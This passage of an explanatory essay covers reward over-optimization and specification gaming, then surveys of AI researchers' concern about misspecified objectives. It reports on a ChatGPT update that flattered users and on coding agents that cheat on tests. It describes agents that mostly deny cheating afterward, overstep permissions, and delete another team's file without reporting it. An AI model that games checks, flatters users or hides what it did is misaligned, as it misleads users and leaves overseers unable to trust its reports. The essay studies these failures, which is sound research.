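Best-of-n sampling already shows that a reward model can fail without RL. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also removes the separate reward model. An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, w, to the other, l. It minimizes −ln σ(r(w) − r(l)), where r is the score the model gives an answer and σ converts the difference in scores to a probability. DPO uses the same loss but replaces r with β · ln(π/π₀), where β is a constant and π/π₀ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when training began. The language model learns directly from a fixed set of labeled pairs, like a classifier, and never trains on its own new output.

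In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods on Reddit summaries, using models of three sizes and seven settings of β. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than a human-written one. As the models moved away from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. With the loosest settings, most models did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for RL fitted these results well, although a simple quadratic in d did about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise describes the rise and fall as common to both kinds of training.

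On a fixed dataset, the loss can improve while preferred answers become less likely, because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in a pair change relative to each other. Suppose a model starts with a 40% chance of writing the preferred answer, 40% for the rejected one and 20% for everything else. After training, the chances might be 20%, 1% and 79%. The loss has improved because the preferred answer is now 20 times as likely as the rejected one, but the model usually writes something that nobody judged. Rafailov and colleagues found that preferred answers became less likely during training. The decline was harmless at first, and some of it even seemed necessary for improvement, but past a certain point the model's summaries got worse.

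A researcher who followed the usual practice in supervised learning would have had little warning of over-optimization, because with DPO, a model's accuracy at identifying the preferred answer in each pair had almost no relation to how well it wrote. Penalizing length did not solve the problem. Over-optimization was common but not inevitable, since the largest model trained with one of the other methods showed little or no decline in quality. GPT-4's verdicts on the writing are only a proxy for readers' opinions.

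A policy can therefore be over-optimized even if its training method isn't labeled RL. It doesn't have to generate its own training data either, although doing so may make the problem worse. DPO still differs from training a digit classifier, because a large language model (LLM) can write an enormous range of texts and people have compared only a few of them. In 2024, five years after the copying summarizers, Rafailov and colleagues observed that learned rewards with misleading correlations were a known and widespread problem in RL, but "not at the forefront of LLM research".

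### A model that flattered its users

Many more people encountered the problem on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

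OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up ratings, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. The trial had the same weakness as Ziegler and colleagues' final test, because it measured whether users approved of a model trained partly on users' approval. The failure became publicly known as "sycophancy", which describes the model's behavior rather than the reward.

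### Programs that pass the tests

Developers also train language models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Flattery is less likely to affect a test result than a person's approval, but tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive. Code that returns the expected answers for those inputs can pass without solving the general problem. Programs evolved by GenProg exploited a similar weakness years earlier.

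Interconnects gives a reason to expect trouble with software agents in particular. A robot that exploits a bug in its simulator usually can't do the same in the physical world, which offers some protection. Software agents lack that protection because they train and work in much the same environment, so habits they learn in training can carry over directly to their work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no earlier submissions, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had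 not.

The instruction in these experiments almost gave the agents permission to cheat, so 33% is not an estimate for everyday work. The large differences between groups are more informative. They came from what the agents read, with no further training, so a model's rate of cheating is not fixed.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text, and breaking set limits to do so counts as cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, from The Next Web, gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. With that many runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models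 could easily be chance.

Most of the models did not admit the cheating when asked about it afterward, according to The Next Web. A successful cheat can therefore look like a solved task unless someone examines the whole run. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at this. The benchmark instead builds known loopholes into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The program can reliably count uses of the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

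Users have also noticed such behavior. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, posted by people who used them. An AI classifier labeled 217 of the reports as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and they don't show how often agents misbehave, because people rarely post about runs that went well. Still, the 217 reports labeled as reward hacking are more than three times as many as the 62 examples in the earlier specification-gaming list, many of which came from researchers' own experiments.

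### From 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The table combines results from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

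| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The tasks and definitions behind these rates differ from the British ones, so the two sets of rates don't form a single series. Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This is ordinary specification gaming, because the agent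 freed the space in a way nobody wanted. The overall rate combines such cases with those in which an agent solves the task honestly but oversteps its permissions.

Cheating rates vary widely between models, which suggests that training capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. The rates for Google DeepMind's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. But the comparison can't show which part of training made the difference, because the developers' methods differ in many ways and the tracker measures only the finished models.

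### Gaming or failure

Victoria Krakovna compiled the best-known list of specification gaming examples. In AI Impacts' earlier *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she called the evidence for specification gaming in general strong, with more than 70 examples. But she thought it was a judgment call whether an example from a language model showed specification gaming or merely a lack of ability.

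Her distinction resembles the one between GPT-3's superstition and its bad multiplication. Later experiments have made some cases easier to judge. Gao and colleagues could see the proxy score rise as the gold score fell, so a failure to optimize doesn't explain the result. The 2026 tests of agents are less conclusive, because outsiders can't see what earned reward in training. An agent that breaks a rule may have learned that such shortcuts earn reward, or it may have lost track of the rule during a long task.

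CyberScoop reports that the AI Security Institute found no relation between cheating and capability, and that its researchers suspect the cheating comes from training and alignment techniques. This is evidence against lack of ability as the main cause, since more capable models should then cheat less, but it doesn't show that a faulty reward is the cause. InternetUA also mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in other, more serious ways. Some cheating in tests may therefore be behavior learned from an earlier reward rather than an attempt to exploit the current task.

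People who train language models can now hardly avoid seeing this behavior, whatever its cause. Even if only 0.8% of runs contain a cheat, someone who examines 100 independent runs has a 55% chance of finding at least one, and at 62.8% the first few runs will almost certainly contain one. The same companies, and often the same teams, now train a single model with word prediction, human preferences and RL. Among researchers who do this work, the difference in experience between the supervised and RL traditions has largely disappeared.

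The gap has not closed for everyone who uses supervised learning. A researcher who works only on next-word prediction can watch the loss fall while imitative falsehoods become more common, and needs a separate test such as TruthfulQA to notice them. Someone who trains an X-ray classifier on labeled images still has to suspect a shortcut before looking for one, as Zech and colleagues did in 2018.

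## What researchers in each subfield say about misspecified objectives

If seeing misspecified objectives in daily work makes researchers take them seriously, RL researchers should be more concerned than people who train image classifiers. The most direct evidence comes from Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. This was before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most language researchers probably had little experience training a model on a reward.

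According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from researchers with 2021 submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations. About two thirds worked in universities, and 38 were PhD students. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, so people with no interest in the future of AI may have been less willing to take part.

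### A question about objectives and danger

Gates described an AI system that runs a company. Its owner tells it to maximize profit, but also to try not to exploit people or run out of money. Gates said that researchers find it hard to turn human intentions into formulas that a system can optimize, and may continue to. Gates then asked what the participant thought of the argument that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that "this is dangerous".

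Of the 95 people who answered, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid and 40 never did. This count favors acceptance because it includes people who also said the argument was invalid. There must be at least 18 of them, since 58 people said at some point that it was invalid. Counting those 18 as against would change the result to 37 for and 58 against.

Some of those who disagreed expected designers to write a sound objective, or to catch any problems in testing. Researchers who had seen an agent ride a bicycle in circles to collect reward might doubt both. Others said that perfect alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) is unnecessary, or that people have alignment problems too. Both views are compatible with believing that objectives often go wrong. Because the question also covered danger, a researcher who regularly saw misspecified rewards but thought them harmless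 could have counted as rejecting the argument.

The analysis recorded each participant's field in two ways, from the participant's own description and from websites and Google Scholar profiles. A participant could belong to several fields. The table shows the share of each group that accepted the argument at some point, and the group's approximate size.

| Field | By own description | By online profile |
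|---|---|---|
| Near-term safety, such as privacy and fairness | 83% (6) | 82% (17) |
| Robotics | 80% (5) | 62% (8) |
| RL | 69% (16) | 70% (20) |
| Theory | 56% (16) | 44% (16) |
| Deep learning | 45% (10) | 65% (26) |
| Language | 43% (13) | 42% (11) |
| Computer vision | 38% (14) | 43% (19) |

The order roughly matches what the experience explanation predicts. More than 60% of people in RL and robotics accepted the argument by either method, while fewer than half of those in language and vision did. But the groups are very small, and the 80% in robotics is four people out of five.

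Of the 16 self-described RL researchers, 11 accepted the argument (69%), compared with 44 of the other 79 participants (56%). With groups of these sizes, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. The gap between RL and vision is wider, and chance would produce one like it only about one time in ten. However, the full analysis has 66 possible pairs among its 12 self-described fields, so a few striking differences are likely even if fields don't matter. Reliably detecting a gap of 13 percentage points would require more than 200 people in each group.

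The two ways of recording researchers' fields also give different results. By one method, most deep-learning researchers rejected the argument and most theory researchers accepted it. By the other, both results reversed. Deep learning means training large neural networks, which researchers do in vision, language and RL, so the label is weak evidence of whether someone has worked with rewards. Gates's team trusted the online profiles more, partly because the person who coded them had more experience by then.

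That person also assigned most of the tags for participants' answers. The tagging was not blind, so knowing a participant's field could have affected how the tagger read an unclear answer. Gates corrected some tags but did not check them all. Gates later called the analyses by field chaotic and warned readers not to trust them, but still planned to approach more RL researchers.

Even an accurate subfield label would be a rough measure of experience, because many RL researchers never design a reward. It would be better to compare people who have designed an objective or seen a system exploit one with people who have done neither, regardless of field. The 83 participants who agreed to share their transcripts may have mentioned such experiences, but the published tags do not record them.

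### What larger surveys measured

Larger surveys could settle whether the gap between fields is real, but they rarely report it. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. One set of questions began with Stuart Russell's statement of the problem of misspecified objectives.

Russell argues that a capable system may maximize a utility function, a formula for how good each outcome is, that doesn't quite match what people value. If the objective depends on only some of the things the system can change, the system will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a planning system divides a delivery van's 24 hours among driving, loading and maintenance, and its objective counts only the parcels delivered that day. Maintenance doesn't add to that count, so the highest-scoring plan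 leaves no time for it.

Respondents judged how important and how hard this problem was, and how valuable it was to work on at the time. Each question had five possible answers, which the table combines into three groups.

| Judgment of Russell's problem | Lowest two answers | Middle answer | Highest two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Difficulty compared with other AI problems | 14% | 29% | 57% |
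| Value of working on it today | 40% | 33% | 27% |

A majority of the researchers thought the problem of misspecified objectives was at least "very important", but only about a quarter thought that working on it now was more valuable than working on other AI problems.

These figures combine all fields. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* charts some of the survey's answers by field, but describes that section as "quite rough". Gates sorted the respondents' specialties by hand, very quickly, and the charts use only each person's first specialty. The written summary draws no conclusion about fields. The charts also concern the priority of safety research and the chance of disaster, not Russell's problem, so even a reliable difference between fields would not show who worried about misspecified objectives.

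The same analysis also compared academics with people in industry, and the results are a reason for caution. Academics were more concerned that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but less concerned that people would cause such a disaster by failing to control AI, even though the first outcome includes the second. AI Impacts had asked different random groups the two questions, and chance or wording may explain the reversal.

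AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 54% thought Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field. They also asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but their main results don't compare concern across areas. The anonymized data are public, so other researchers could make that comparison with far more people than Gates interviewed.

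Grace and colleagues also cite the *NLP Community Metasurvey* (2022), which surveyed people who publish on language processing. Of 327 respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. This suggests that many language researchers were concerned before ChatGPT. Finding out whether they were less concerned than RL researchers would require asking both groups the same question.

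### Different questions, different worries

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed survey responses from 4,260 people who had posted papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language. The survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. Only 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and another 3.4% concerned existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

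The difference between 4% here and 54% in the AI Impacts survey is largely due to the different questions. A researcher may think misspecified objectives are very important and still worry most about criminals using AI. The AI Impacts respondents had also just read an argument for the problem, which may have made it seem more important. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as experts on the future and asking them for probabilities. That criticism applies less to the questions about Russell's problem, where researchers judge an argument about their own subject.

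The categories in the 2024 survey may also hide concern about objectives. Bias accounted for 4.5% of answers and poor performance for 4.0%. A researcher who worked on the medical program that used cost as a measure of need might well describe its failure as bias, while an RL researcher might describe the same failure as a misspecified objective. A count of answers about "alignment" would then include only the RL researcher's concern.

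O'Donovan and colleagues compared answers by gender, by employer and by whether respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable. They did not compare answers by research field, even though they had drawn their sample partly from papers on vision and language. The survey left AGI undefined, but the term usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Of the respondents who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

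*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. About three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet a third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

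The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such terms. Learning about the arguments may have made people concerned, but people who are already concerned have more reason to read them. The sample included about ten professional safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship program, who would strengthen the link between familiarity and concern whichever one caused the other. Field compared academics, industry workers and safety researchers, but did not compare RL researchers with vision or language researchers.

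### Russell, Sutton, Hinton and Bengio

Unlike the surveys, a few well-known careers show how one person's views developed. Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the 1999 theorem on reward shaping, seems at first to fit the experience explanation. In 2014 he wrote the argument that AI Impacts later used. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior, instead of pursuing a fixed objective.

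Stuart Russell was interested in the consequences of powerful AI before the shaping paper. His 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig included a section on what would happen if AI research succeeded. When he explained misspecified objectives in 2014, he compared them to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, rather than using the shaping paper's examples of a bicycle and a soccer robot. His work on rewards may have helped him state the problem precisely, but it probably wasn't what first led him to think about advanced AI.

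Andrew Ng, who was first author on the same 1999 paper, was much less concerned about what such failures meant for the future of humanity. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was dismissing a distant danger, and presumably still knew that a badly chosen reward bonus can ruin a policy.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, has taken misspecified rewards seriously as a technical problem. The 2018 edition of the field's standard textbook, which he wrote with Andrew Barto, warns that systems may find unexpected ways to get reward, some of them dangerous. Yet in 2023 he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not fear it. He is calm about AI because he has a different view of what would be a good outcome, not because he thinks rewards are easy to write.

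Field notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, known for neural-network research, much of it outside RL, now argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization. Hinton left Google in 2023 and told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Bengio told a US Senate committee that year that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or centuries away, might arrive within years or decades. Both men described revising their expectations of what AI could do and when, rather than encountering problems with a reward function.

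Hinton and Bengio also worry about more than misspecified objectives. Hinton told the newspaper that he feared people would use AI to do harm, a danger that would remain even if every system did exactly what its user wanted. Bengio became alarmed about the speed of progress before he wrote at length about rewards that lead AI agents to pursue the wrong goals.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks. According to Field, LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. These researchers are famous partly for their opinions, so their views aren't evidence of how common any position is. But LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio, like Ng's with Russell, shows that researchers who share a technical background can reach opposite conclusions about AI.

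### Other explanations for concern

An alternative explanation is that RL researchers had heard more about the problem. Safety researchers often described it in terms of agents, actions and rewards, which RL researchers already used. Even Russell's more general version of the argument concerns systems that make decisions. An image classifier only chooses a label, so it has few other variables to push to extremes. Someone who trains classifiers could reasonably think the argument was about another kind of system.

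The interviews give this explanation some support. RL researchers were more likely than others to have heard of both AI safety and alignment, with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.3. Computer-vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety. These links are statistically clearer than any link between working in RL and accepting the argument, although Gates's team tested many correlations without correcting for that.

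Among researchers whose online profiles placed them in inference, the use of data to estimate unknown quantities, 88% accepted the argument. This was the highest share of any field, though the group had fewer than ten people. Inference does not involve designing rewards, but it had the strongest correlation with having heard of alignment, at 0.38. If these few people are typical, hearing about the problem mattered more than working with rewards.

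Five to six months after Gates's interviews, 42 of the 82 people who replied to a follow-up message said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Arguments can therefore influence researchers who have no new experience with failing systems. The question was yes-or-no, so the replies don't show how many people became more concerned. Some may also have said yes out of politeness.

However, 30 of the 55 people who accepted the argument had never heard of AI alignment. They may have known the idea under another name or recognized the problem from their own work. Some participants who did not want to work on alignment told Gates that they would first need to see examples of such problems in existing systems, as one would expect if seeing failures makes people take them seriously.

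RL researchers could also have been concerned about misspecified objectives before they chose the field. RL attracts people who want to build general agents that learn to act in the world, and they may already have thought about what a powerful agent would do. If so, new PhD students in RL should be about as concerned as their professors, whereas concern that comes from watching rewards fail should grow over a career.

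The available figures don't show concern growing with experience. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found that researchers with five years of experience or less were more worried about advanced AI than senior ones in the 2022 survey. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. Age made little difference in Gates's interviews either. But these comparisons mix all fields, and younger researchers may differ from older ones for other reasons, so they are only weak evidence against the experience explanation. Comparing new and senior researchers within RL would be a fairer test.

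Researchers' expectations about AGI may matter more than either. In the interviews, people who thought that AGI would eventually arrive were more likely to accept the argument about objectives. Vision researchers were less likely than others to expect AGI, and none of the language researchers expected it within 50 years. Someone who expects AI to remain a set of narrow tools can see a flawed objective as an ordinary bug, and many digital evolution researchers may have seen theirs that way.

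Participants who expected AGI within 50 years, or only after more than 200, accepted the argument more often than those who expected it in 50 to 200 years. Between the two large surveys, researchers' forecasts changed quickly without a matching change in their concern about objectives. Grace and colleagues report that the year by which respondents thought machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Over the same period, the share who thought Russell's problem at least very important fell from 58% to 54%.
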